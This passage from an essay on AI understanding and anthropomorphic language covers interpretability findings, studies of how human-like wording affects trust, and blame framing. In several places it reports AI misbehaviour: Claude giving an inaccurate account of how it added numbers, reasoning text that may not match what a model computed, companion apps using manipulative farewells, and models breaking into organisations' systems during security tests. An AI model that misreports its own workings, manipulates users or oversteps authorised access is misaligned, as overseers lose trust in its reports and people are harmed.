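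At first the network only memorised its training sums. It soon got all of them right but did badly on others, like the bank clerk who had learned a table of yearly results by heart. The researchers kept training it on the same sums, and after about 10,000 passes its accuracy on sums it had never seen jumped to nearly 100 per cent. This delayed jump is called *grokking*, and a researcher first noticed it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

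Nanda and colleagues worked out what had formed inside the network. It represents each number as a point on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. On an ordinary clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150. Together they make 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60 degrees, which ends at 2. The network therefore needs no separate step to subtract 12.

It works with the coordinates of the points, so it has to use the formulas for adding angles:

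cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

For 9, the cosine is 0 and the sine is −1. For 5, the cosine is −0.87 and the sine is 0.5. The formulas give 0.5 and 0.87, the cosine and sine of 60 degrees.

The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The right answer, 2, scores 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 score only slightly less, at 0.87. To widen the gap, the network does the same addition on several circles at once, with the numbers going round some circles faster than others. The table gives the scores for 9 + 5 on an invented clock that uses three circles.

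| Possible answer | 30° per hour | 90° per hour | 150° per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | 0 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 12 or 4 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 11 or 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 or 6 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 9 or 7 | −0.87 | 0 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

The faster circles give high scores to some wrong answers, but these differ from circle to circle, so only the answer 2 scores well on all three. The real network combined five circles.

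To find out when this circuit arose, the researchers disabled either the circuit or everything else at various points in training. The circuit had been forming while the network still seemed to be only memorising. The jump came last, as a training penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

This refutes the claim that such a network can only store replies. It is less clear that the network understands addition, because a real clock adds in the same way and nobody thinks the clock understands. If the hour hand starts at twelve and moves on nine hours and then five, it ends at two, and the method works for every pair of hours. One difference is that a clockmaker built the rule into the clock, whereas the network learned a general rule from a list of cases. But the network can only use its rule to add, while the clerk can also explain hers, apply it to a loan and say when it doesn't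 apply.

The circuit also stays fixed once training ends. Researchers separately study whether a model can find a new rule on the spot, using ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few examples of a transformation and must apply it to a new case. Beckmann and Queloz say that this is typically harder for language models than for people, although the leading models now solve most of the original puzzles.

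### Familiar and unfamiliar names

The interpretability research closest to everyday recognition is about names. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested Gemma 2, a family of small language models from Google, on the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Then they looked for features that were active on one group but not the other. The best features distinguished known from unknown names in all four categories. One was active on known names such as "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on unknown names such as "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

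To test whether these features affect the model's behaviour, the researchers added one to its inner numbers x, replacing x with x + αd, where d is the feature's direction and α sets how much of it is added. They asked the version of Gemma 2 trained for conversation 100 questions about unknown names. Without any change, it declined to answer some of them. With the "unknown" feature added, the smallest model declined nearly all. When the researchers changed the weights so that no part of the model could write to that feature, the model declined far fewer. They could also make it decline to answer about a famous basketball player, or invent facts about a player who does not exist. The features apparently work by changing how much the later layers draw on the name when they retrieve facts.

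The push was about twice the size of the model's whole normal activity at that point, and the effects were weaker in two larger models. When the researchers asked the model directly whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for names it didn't know, and the features shifted this only slightly. Ferrando and colleagues do not claim that the model has any wider knowledge of itself.

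*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The features that lead the chatbot to say it can't answer seem to be active by default. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress them. The chatbot therefore replies "basketball" when someone asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologises when the name is Michael Batkin. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, the chatbot named a sport apparently at random, sometimes chess.

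This is a little like a lock, since the model declines to answer by default and a familiar name lets it answer. But a familiar name can also lead it to answer when it doesn't know the answer. Asked for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Several of the "known" features were weakly active, probably because his name was familiar, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline. A porter can make much the same mistake when he recognises a visitor but calls him by the wrong name.

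The disjunction problem arises inside a language model too, because whether the active state was false depends on what it means. It was false if it means "I have the answer", but correct if it means only "this name is familiar", in which case the mistake came later. On the first reading, the supposed error concerns what the model itself contains, whereas the phone was wrong about the twin only because somebody wanted her kept out.

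The experiments on Claude had limits like those on Gemma. The researchers had to intervene strongly, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. A later note in the Transformer Circuits Thread (August 2025) reports that when Claude plays a small child, an "I don't know" feature becomes more active even though the model can normally answer the question. The feature therefore depends partly on what the character would say. Researchers choose such labels after looking at where a feature is active and what it does, and a label like "known entity" can easily become what Drew McDermott called a wishful mnemonic.

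### Correct definitions and words that don't rhyme

Finding a good mechanism in a model does not show how often the model uses it. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, could explain an ABAB rhyme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to fill in a missing word in such a poem, it chose one that did not rhyme, and then correctly identified the word as not rhyming.

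*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to question exams as tests of machines. Exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a few regular ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will write every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few good questions will expose the mistake. The paper treats an interpretation of a concept as a way of marking every possible example or definition as right or wrong. A set of questions is a *keystone* if any interpretation people hold that matches the correct one on those questions also matches it everywhere else. A model has *potemkin understanding*, named after the sham villages of Russian legend, if it matches the correct interpretation on the keystone but differs from it elsewhere.

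The researchers used a correct definition as the keystone and tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still misclassified about 27 per cent of examples, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They also failed 40 per cent of the tasks that asked for a new example, and the same share of those that asked for a change to an existing one.

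In another test, each model produced an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept and later had to say which it was. On average, the models contradicted themselves about 11 per cent of the time. GPT-4o did so 32 per cent of the time, but o3-mini, which was trained to reason at length before answering, did so less than 2 per cent of the time. These contradictions suggest that the models' errors often come from inconsistency rather than a single stable misunderstanding.

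The study's weak point is its comparison with people. The researchers give examples of mistakes that no person who understood the concept would make, but they did not give the whole test to a group of people. A correct definition is also weak evidence of understanding, since students often recite definitions they can't use. Mancoridis and colleagues tried a stricter standard, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition, and found that models that met it did only modestly better on further questions.

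All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and models have improved a great deal since, so the failure rates can't be assumed to describe current chatbots. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason before answering, failed about as often as the others on the main tasks, so such training had not removed the problem by then. Higher exam scores don't settle whether newer models still have it, since the complaint is that exams written for people may miss the mistakes machines make.

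### A map with impossible streets

A second set of tests checks whether a model's answers are consistent with a single picture of the world. Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained networks on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, such as "north, then east", for *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). The street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. The networks proposed a next turn that the streets allowed nearly 100 per cent of the time, and they usually found the shortest route.

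Getting the next step right is weaker evidence than it looks. In one of the researchers' examples, players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows, and any column that isn't full is a legal choice. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the grid, yet its move is legal in more than 99 per cent of positions.

The researchers therefore compared longer continuations. A model makes a compression error if it treats two routes to the same corner as allowing different onward journeys, and a distinction error if it misses that two different corners differ in at least one onward journey. The taxi networks did badly. The researchers reconstructed the map implied by the networks' directions and found streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. Keyon Vafa told MIT News that forcing detours by closing just one per cent of the streets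 cut the networks' accuracy from nearly 100 per cent to 67 per cent.

A push-button lock would pass both tests. It keeps exact track of which digits someone has pressed, because its maker designed each of its few states. A lock can therefore have the coherence that the taxi networks lacked. But the networks found short routes across a city even though nobody had given them a map.

Vafa and colleagues found similar incoherence in networks trained on Othello. This is compatible with the evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board, because a probe can show that a model has information about each square and uses it, without showing that the model does so consistently in every position. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) likewise warns that probes may wrongly suggest a sound world model, and cites work that found Othello-GPT's world model to be fragmented.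 It also criticises Vafa's method for depending on a threshold. Language models give every continuation some probability, so the researchers must choose how much probability counts as allowing it. The taxi networks show that correct answers can come from an incoherent map, but they were small and did only one thing, so their failures don't show how a current chatbot would do.

Beckmann and Queloz attribute such mixed results to a "motley mix" of mechanisms in the model, which often work on the same question at once. To add 36 and 59, for example, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one mechanism that puts the total near 92 and others that work out its last digit. Researchers have also found a circuit that handles the logical form of an argument correctly, but a model may still reject a valid argument because its conclusion is absurd, such as "some apples are institutions". People make this mistake too,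 but Beckmann and Queloz think that people are better at noticing and overriding it, and that a model's answers therefore deserve less trust than a person's, even when some of the mechanisms behind them are sound.

### The octopus on the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means, however well its mechanisms work. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker intends to convey by it. The intention usually concerns something outside language, such as getting a window open. Training text contains the expressions but none of the intentions, so in their view a system cannot learn from it which intention goes with which expression.

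Bender and Koller imagine two people on separate islands who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but then the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with a few sticks. Bender and Koller say the octopus can't help, because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

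The argument divided the field. In a 2022 poll of 480 language researchers, 51 per cent agreed that a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer cited the poll in their 2023 review of the debate.

The story now looks wrong as a prediction about behaviour. Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, a model from 2019, the bear question and got useless replies, but today's chatbots give sensible advice. Bender and Koller could reply that the newer models were simply trained on far more text about bears, and that good advice doesn't show that a system knows what the advice is about.

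Other philosophers and scientists reply that much of a word's meaning lies in its connections with other words. Nobody understands "bachelor" without connecting it to "unmarried", and text is full of such connections. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defended this view for language models in 2022. The view accounts well for phrases such as "compound interest" but less well for ones such as "the smell of coffee".

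A related reply is that text may supply nearly all the structure, so that very little contact with the world is enough to connect that structure to it. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave language models a few examples that linked words such as "north" to positions in a grid. The larger models could then apply direction words correctly in grids with other layouts. Similarly, someone with an accurate but unlabelled map can name all the towns once she has identified two or three. So the octopus might be much closer to knowing about bears than Bender and Koller allow.

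Their argument also applies only to training on text. Developers now train many chatbots on pictures as well, and on programs whose results a computer can check. Bender and Koller accepted that examples of what a program should output add something beyond its text. People who make the separate argument that meaning requires a body, or a stake in what happens, will still be unconvinced.

### What the findings leave open about experience

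These findings all concern function, meaning what an inner state responds to, what it affects and whether it covers new cases. None of them shows whether the model experiences anything.

How much such research could reveal about consciousness depends on which theory of consciousness is right. According to global workspace theory, a mind is conscious of whatever information it makes available to many of its processes at once. Researchers could look for such an arrangement in a network, though finding a feature for a bridge would not be enough. John Searle held that consciousness depends on the biological powers of the brain, in which case a program's organisation cannot produce it. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory ties consciousness to the physical structure of the hardware, so the same model could be conscious on one machine and not on another. People who accept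 all the same experiments on Claude's features can therefore disagree about whether Claude is conscious.

Asking the chatbot doesn't help much. After the researchers turned up a single feature, Claude said it was a bridge. Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, and it described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the one. But inside the model they had found the estimate and the separate calculation of the last digits. The training text contains many explanations of sums by people who did carry the one and many descriptions of feelings by people who had them, so a model trained on it could describe feelings fluently whether or not it had any.

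## Does human-like wording change what people believe about AI?

An engineer can look inside a network to check how well the word "understands" fits it. People who read in a newspaper that a chatbot understands questions usually can't, and critics fear that they will take the word in its full everyday sense. For a long time, critics assumed this more often than they tested it. A test needs two descriptions of the same system and a measure of what people believe after reading each. How much the result matters depends partly on how often people encounter human-like descriptions of AI.

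### How common the wording is

Any count needs a rule for what makes a sentence human-like. A list of verbs such as "think" and "know" would miss "the model struggles with long sentences". Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, managed without a list by relying on the fact that English speakers call a person "he" or "she" and a thing "it". Their program hides the words for the system in a sentence, and a language model trained to fill gaps computes how likely each pronoun would be in that place. The score of the sentence is

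A = log(P_human / P_non-human),

where P_human is the combined probability of pronouns such as "he" and "she", P_non-human is that of pronouns such as "it", and the logarithm is the natural one. A score of 0 means that the two kinds are equally likely, and a score of 1 means that a human pronoun is about 2.7 times as likely. Suppose that in "___ struggles with long sentences" the human pronouns have a combined probability of 0.30 and the others 0.15. The ratio is 2, so the score is 0.69. If the figures for "we tested ___ on long sentences" are 0.01 and 0.20, the score is about −3.

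To check the measure, two of the researchers read 400 sentences without seeing the scores and marked those that ascribed feelings, thoughts or human-like behaviour to a system. The marked sentences were more likely to have above-average scores. The team then scored sentences about a "model", "system", "algorithm" or similar term in the abstracts of about 600,000 computer science and statistics papers from 2007 to 2023. The average score rose over the period, and papers about language models scored higher than other papers. The headlines and opening lines of almost 14,000 news reports on such research scored higher than the abstracts but showed no significant rise.

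Most sentences were still plain. In a random sample, the average score was −3.28, meaning a non-human pronoun was about 27 times as likely as a human one. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, used a version of the same measure, but their figures sound far higher. They counted human-like wording in 34 per cent of abstracts in January 2023 and 40 per cent in December 2024. Among papers that mention large language models, the share rose from just over 40 per cent to 48 per cent.

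The two results are consistent because Ibrahim and Cheng counted an abstract if even one of its sentences scored above 0, so more than a third of abstracts can include a human-like sentence even when 95 per cent of mentions are plain. For example, if each mention of a system independently had a 5 per cent chance of scoring above 0, an abstract with eight mentions would have a 34 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁸) of containing at least one that did.

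Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune, who study technical communication, searched a large collection of news articles for mental verbs with "AI" or "ChatGPT" as their subject, and found fewer than concern about such language would suggest. They had to judge each verb in context, since "AI needs more data" no more implies a mind than "the car needs petrol". AnthroScore picks up headlines that a list of mental verbs misses, such as those where a system "beats" or "fools" somebody. Cheng and colleagues looked only at headlines and opening lines, where writers compete hardest for attention.

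Neither method counts misleading sentences. One of the high-scoring examples from Cheng and colleagues begins "Large language models don't actually think", which warns against the belief critics fear. The program scores it highly because thinking is something people do, even when a sentence denies it.

### Two descriptions of one product

In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) invented sixteen products, including a restaurant guide, a share-trading app, a driverless lorry and a military drone, and wrote two short advertisements for each. In the human-like version, the restaurant guide "understands" the user's tastes and "remembers" her ratings. In the plain version, it "creates a model" of her tastes and "stores" the ratings. The 954 participants saw the products in eight pairs, with one product in each pair randomly assigned the human-like version and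 the other the plain version. They said which product they would be more likely to trust for their own use, which they thought would give its users better output, or both.

If the style made no difference, the human-like descriptions would get about half of the choices. They got 51 per cent in both cases, with 2,544 choices to 2,441 for trust and 2,529 to 2,439 for better output. If the choices were independent of one another, the margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points either way, so any average effect was small.

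An average like this could hide effects that cancel out, and some pairs did depart from it. In the first of the two rounds, participants trusted the restaurant guide and the share-trading app more with human-like descriptions, choosing those versions 57 per cent of the time, but they trusted the drones less, at 43 per cent. The human-like descriptions used words of thinking and knowing for the apps and words of independent action for the drones. In the second round, the researchers applied each kind of wording to other products. Participants had chosen the versions with words of thinking 56.5 per cent of the time in the first round, but chose them only 49.8 per cent of the time when the words described a language tutor and a shopping assistant. The first-round apps, now described with words of action, still did slightly better with the human-like version. This suggests that the earlier preference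 depended more on the products than on words like "understands". With so many comparisons, chance alone would also have produced one or two apparent effects.

The contrast between the versions was weaker than it might have been because Inie and colleagues changed only one kind of human-like wording at a time and left the others in place. Even the plain description of the lorry included the phrase "never gets tired or distracted". Participants also had to choose one product from each pair, and many explained that they distrusted both and had picked the one that could do less damage. One participant trusted AI more to carry goods than to carry people. If considerations like these decided most choices, changing a verb was unlikely to affect them.

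A few participants misunderstood the plain versions. The human-like text described an email assistant as "powered by artificial intelligence", while the plain text described it as "powered by automatic pattern matching". A participant who read the plain text wrote that she would trust the assistant with her data "more than any AI". She had formed her view of AI long before the experiment, and the wording affected whether she applied that view to the assistant.

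Other evidence also suggests that the name of a technology matters more than the verbs around it. In two studies in 2022, with 397 and 622 people, Markus Langer and colleagues called decision-making systems "artificial intelligence", "an algorithm", "a computer program" and so on. The name affected how complex people thought the system was and, in some settings, how much they trusted it. "Artificial intelligence" is arguably the most human-like of these names, but it also suggests new and powerful technology, so the result doesn't show that people thought the systems had minds.

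### Reading several pages about AI

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, used much longer texts than a sentence or two in an advertisement. They gave people seven or eight pages from news reports and explanatory articles about either language models or the recommendation systems that suggest films and purchases. They edited each set into two versions, one with more human-like wording than the other. For example, readers of one version were told that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while readers of the other were told that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The analysis covered the 815 US residents who passed a reading test.

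Participants answered questions before and after reading. The questions gave thirteen measures of what participants believed, including beliefs about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of it, whether it will match human doctors and teachers, how far testing can make it safe, and whether it is good for society. The researchers compared how much each group's answers had changed.

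The researchers reported the results as *Bayes factors*, which can support the absence of an effect as well as its presence. A factor of 5 in favour of no effect means that the results are five times as probable if the wording has no effect as they are if it has an effect of a size the researchers assumed to be plausible. When they combined the results for the two technologies, twelve of the thirteen measures favoured no effect, and the other, on whether AI will teach as well as human teachers, was inconclusive. For language models alone, seven measures favoured no effect, five were inconclusive, and the one on teaching gave weak evidence of an effect. These results changed little when the researchers assumed larger or smaller plausible effects.

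To check whether reading a text could change people's answers in one sitting, Hou and colleagues gave a fifth group of 97 people alarming articles about the dangers of AI. These readers came to think worse of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor about 147,000) and had less faith in safety testing (Bayes factor 37). Human-like wording made no apparent difference on either measure, and this null result is informative because the articles showed that a text could change those answers. The articles did not clearly change any of the other eleven measures, so the experiment may have been unable to detect any effect of a text on them.

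Each participant also described a conversation between a person and a chatbot before and after reading. If human-like wording spreads from writers to readers, participants who read it should have used more of it themselves. For the articles on language models, the results were about eighteen times as probable if the wording made no difference as if it did. The results for the articles on recommendation systems were inconclusive.

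Hou and colleagues point out that effects too small for their experiment to detect could still matter when a text reaches very many people, and that effects could build up over years. A wording that changed one reader's mind in a hundred would go unnoticed in groups of about 360. The result also doesn't contradict everything critics have said, because neither Hou's team nor Inie's asked readers whether the system thinks, understands or feels anything. Both teams tested consequences that critics expect such beliefs to have. Readers might have come to believe that a language model has a mind without changing their views about safety testing.

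The lack of an effect has at least two possible explanations, with opposite implications. Readers may take "learns" and "decides" in a thin technical sense when the subject is a machine, as Bowdle and Gentner's theory of familiar metaphors would suggest, in which case the words do little harm. Or people may have absorbed a human-like picture of AI so thoroughly, from films as well as news, that reading a few pages in either style doesn't change it. The participant who preferred "pattern matching" to "any AI" seems to fit the second explanation. To decide between the two, researchers would need readers who had not yet formed a picture of the technology, and such readers are now hard to find.

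### Metaphors that set expectations

A description might have more effect on people who then use the system, because it sets their expectations. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, studied this with metaphors that compared an assistant to, for example, a toddler, a teenager or an experienced butler. In their main experiment, 260 people saw a metaphor and then worked with the assistant. A human secretly operated it without knowing which metaphor each participant had seen, so the assistant's skill was the same for everyone.

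After using the assistant, people judged it more favourably and were more willing to keep using it if they had first read a metaphor that suggested low competence rather than high competence. The researchers attribute this to disappointment, because someone who expects an expert notices each mistake, while someone who expects a toddler is pleasantly surprised by an adult's performance. But in another of their studies, people who had not yet tried a system were more attracted to those described with metaphors that suggested competence and warmth. A company that overstates what its product can do may therefore attract customers and then lose them when the product disappoints.

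This is a clear effect of the words used to describe a system, but it does not show that human-like wording increases trust, because all the metaphors were human. They differed in how capable and how friendly a person they suggested. The experiment also suggests that "human-like" is too broad a category. "It's a toddler" and "it's an expert" are equally human-like but lead users to expect very different things, so an experiment that mixed them might well find no effect on average.

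### When the system itself talks like a person

A manufacturer can say that its car "chooses" a route, or it can give the car a name and a voice. Inie and colleagues call the first anthropomorphising by description and the second by design. Critics often cite experiments on design as evidence about description, but the two need not have similar effects.

Research on design goes back to the 1990s, when Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves at Stanford University argued that people treat computers as social actors, applying habits learned with other people even when they know they are dealing with a machine. In one experiment by Nass and his colleagues, people took a lesson on a computer and then rated how well it had taught them. They gave higher ratings when the same computer asked the questions than when they answered on another computer or on paper, much as they might spare the feelings of a teacher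 who asked them directly. Afterwards, they denied having been polite to the computer.

This helps to explain why a correct description may do little to protect people. If people are polite to a computer without believing that it has feelings, telling them that it has none won't stop them. But the effect may not be permanent. The psychologist Evelien Heyselaar repeated the experiment on desktop computers for a 2023 paper and found no sign of politeness. She suggested that people treat a technology socially while it is new to them. Chatbots are newer than desktop computers and can hold a conversation, so her result doesn't show that people have stopped responding socially to machines in general.

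Human-like design has raised trust in several experiments. Adam Waytz and colleagues put people in a driving simulator with a car that steered itself, and those whose car had a name, a gender and a voice trusted it more. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) cites this result along with similar ones for robots. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) cites an analysis that combined many studies of robots and found the same tendency across a wide range of machines.

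*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports that human-like design led people to see an AI as more human, but that its effect on trust varied from one country to another. The experiment measured trust both by asking participants about it and by seeing how much they would risk on the AI. Each participant got 100 points, worth real money, and could send any number of them to the AI. The experimenters tripled the points sent, and the AI then decided how many to return. For example, a participant who sent 40 points gave the AI 120, and she ended with 120 if it returned 60 but only 60 if it returned none.

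Different parts of a chatbot's design also have different effects. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people hold more than 2,000 conversations with chatbots that differed in friendliness, ability and empathy. Friendliness and signs that the chatbot grasped the user's point of view predicted both how human it seemed and how much people trusted it. Ability predicted trust but not how human the chatbot seemed.

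Michelle Cohn and colleagues found that changing "the system" to "I" in a program's replies did not make the program seem more human overall. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the change affected how accurate and how risky people thought the answers were only in some settings, and not always in the same direction. A single pronoun in a reply may therefore have as little effect as a single verb in an advertisement. Adding a spoken voice had a clearer effect than changing the pronoun.

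A real chatbot combines many such features. Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, sorted the human-like expressions in ChatGPT's replies into seventeen types, from "I think" and "Glad you enjoyed it!" to apologies and signs of sympathy. They used 2,000 replies from a public collection, half of them chosen because they contained words like "I" and "you", and added replies to questions designed to draw out such language. Their list therefore shows the range of these expressions but not how often an ordinary user meets them. They also interpreted the replies broadly, counting even "I don't have a personal name like a human" as a sign of self-awareness, though a chatbot can hardly deny being a person without using human-like language.

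### Which mental traits go with trust

Trust in AI may depend on which mental capacities people think it has. Clara Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Stephen Fleming asked people how much they attributed various mental capacities to ChatGPT and measured how readily they took its advice. Freire and colleagues report that people who attributed more knowledge, memory and reasoning to it took more of its advice. Those who attributed more emotions and feelings to it took slightly less, and belief that it was conscious was not associated with taking more.

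The phrases "the chatbot knows" and "the chatbot feels" seem to carry different risks. Queloz's bow-tie account separates knowing from feeling, as many people apparently already do. The finding also means that persuading the public that chatbots have no feelings might not change how much they rely on wrong answers.

The study does not show that seeing intelligence in the machine caused people to take its advice. Good answers could have led people both to think it intelligent and to trust it. The fear of human-like wording often depends on a chain of such links, in which the words make people see a mind, seeing a mind makes them trust the machine, and trust makes them less careful. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* uses a similar chain to predict that human-like features go with seeing less risk, since those features go with more trust, and trust goes with seeing less risk.

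Two correlations don't determine a third. If human-likeness correlates with trust at 0.5, and trust correlates with perceived risk at −0.5, the correlation between human-likeness and perceived risk can lie anywhere from −1 to 0.5. People might trust a friendly machine more and still think it more dangerous, perhaps because they fear being manipulated. Researchers have to test the effect of wording on each outcome directly, as Inie and colleagues did for trust.

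The experiments on design and description used different people, tasks and measures, so we can't directly compare the sizes of their effects. Still, there are reasons to expect the way a chatbot talks to influence beliefs more than descriptions of it do. People usually read a description once and forget most of it, but they see how the chatbot talks in every reply. The chatbot also responds to what they say. When it answers the point of a badly worded question, the user gets what looks like direct evidence that it understands, which a newspaper report can't provide. Freire and colleagues cite a finding that people who use language models more often are also more willing to attribute some consciousness to them. This may be because conversation produces the belief, or because people inclined to the belief have more conversations.

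### Whether researchers mislead themselves

Scientists choose much of the wording that the public later reads, and they spend more time with it than anyone. In his complaint about wishful mnemonics, Drew McDermott argued that such wording can mislead scientists even though they know how the systems work.

Ibrahim and Cheng make a broader version of this complaint. As Freire and colleagues summarise it, human-centred assumptions influence which questions researchers ask about language models, which tests they set and how they interpret the results. On this view, human-like wording is a symptom of a habit that may keep researchers from considering other approaches. A likely example is testing models with exams written for people, which the work on potemkin understanding questioned.

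But treating a model like a person has also led to discoveries. Cheng and colleagues, who want authors to avoid misleading human-like wording, note that telling a model to "think step by step" improves its results on many tasks. They call this a double bind, because the systems work best when users address them in language that encourages a false picture of them. An engineer who avoided the word "think" might have been slower to try this prompt.

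Many models now write a long passage before they give an answer, and their makers call this "thinking" or "reasoning". Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argue that these names give researchers false confidence. The passage reads like a person working through a problem, so researchers assume that its steps produced the answer and that they can check the answer by checking the steps.

Experiments from Kambhampati's group give grounds for doubt. The group trained small networks to find a route through a maze by first writing out the steps of a search, then trained others on steps taken from unrelated mazes. The second set found routes about as well as the first, and in some cases better. Text that looks like working can therefore improve answers even if its content is irrelevant. Commercial chatbots are very different from these small networks, and their intermediate text may well contribute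 more. But Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it had added 36 and 59 did not match the mechanisms that researchers found, which gives a similar reason for caution about larger models.

All this is evidence that the text can differ from the process behind it, but not that the word "reasoning" misled anybody. According to Freire and colleagues, Kambhampati's group showed that such terms had led experts to overestimate systems and pursue questionable lines of research. But the group relied on examples of what researchers have written and done, not on an experiment that gave experts the same results under different names. Text that reads like careful thought could mislead researchers whatever they call it. The proposed replacement, "intermediate computations", isn't neutral either, because it suggests that the written steps are the ones the model computed, which Kambhampati and his colleagues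 doubt.

### Which of the feared harms have experimental support

Freire and colleagues sort twenty-one concerns about human-like views of AI into five overlapping groups. They acknowledge that few of the studies they reviewed varied the human-like framing itself, which is necessary to show that the framing causes the harm. The table lists one concern from each group, with evidence they cite or evidence from the experiments above.

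| Group | Example of a concern | What experiments have found | Did the experiments vary how human-like the wording or system was? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and trust | People overrate a system and rely on it too much | No overall effect of descriptions on trust, but more trust in several studies of design | Yes |
| Feelings | Companies exploit users' attachment to a chatbot | Companion apps used manipulative farewells to keep users talking | No, they examined the farewells |
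| Control over one's own decisions | People accept answers without thinking | Wrong advice lowered scores on a reasoning test | No, they varied whether the advice was right |
| Responsibility and moral standing | People blame the machine in place of its makers | Describing AI as an agent or as an instrument affected whom people blamed | Yes |
| Society and institutions | Talk of future catastrophe distracts people from present harms | Reading about catastrophe did not reduce concern about present harms | No, they varied the subject |

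The first and fourth rows have the most direct support, though the evidence for the first is more about how machines are designed than how they are described. Even there, more trust is not always harmful, since a driver who trusts a safe car a little more may just be better informed. To show that people trust a machine too much, an experiment must compare their trust with how often the machine is right, and most of the studies above did not.

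Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave did vary how often the machine was right. In three experiments with 1,372 people, they offered participants an AI assistant during a test in which the obvious answer is often wrong. Correct advice raised scores, and faulty advice lowered them below those of people without an assistant. Consulting the assistant also made people more confident, even when it led them to the wrong answer. Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender. It is a serious harm, but they did not test whether a less human-like assistant would have reduced it. People also follow faulty satellite navigation, even though hardly anyone mistakes it for a person.

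The evidence about attachment comes largely from people who chose to use companion chatbots. An analysis of 582 posts in an online forum for Replika, an artificial-friend app, found that some users felt obliged to look after the chatbot's supposed needs, occasionally ahead of their own. In a study of 1,131 users of another service, Character.AI, those who used it for companionship tended to have lower well-being, especially if they used it intensively. But lonely people may be more likely to seek such company, and people who post about their troubles are not typical users. These studies show that some users form strong attachments, but they can't show how much of this is due to the words "friend" and "companion" in the advertising and how much is due to the chatbot's questions based on what users said earlier about their day.

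The experiment in the last row weakens the critics' case. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that people who read about AI as a threat to humanity worried more about catastrophe but no less about harms that already exist. Governments and funders could still neglect present harms even if readers don't, because they have to divide a fixed budget between the two.

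## Who is held responsible when a report says that the AI did it?

A reader may finish a news report with no opinion about whether a machine has a mind but a firm one about who is to blame. In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their models had entered the computer systems of real organisations during security tests. A reporter could describe such an event in at least three ways:

- The model broke into the company.
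- The developer's test let its model break in.
- A company was broken into.

All three can be true at once, but each leaves something out. The first omits the people who built the model, gave it the task and failed to cut it off from the internet. The second mentions the developer but not the victim, and "let" leaves it unclear whether anyone wanted the model to break in. The third mentions only the victim.

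In linguistics, the *agent* of a sentence is whoever or whatever it presents as doing something. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) explains that readers tend to assume that an agent acts on purpose, is aware of things and causes what happens. Some sentences imply only a cause, such as "The storm broke the window". "The model broke into the company" also suggests a purpose, because "break into" usually describes a deliberate act. "Hacked" and "cheated" suggest a purpose too, while "gained access to" does so less strongly.

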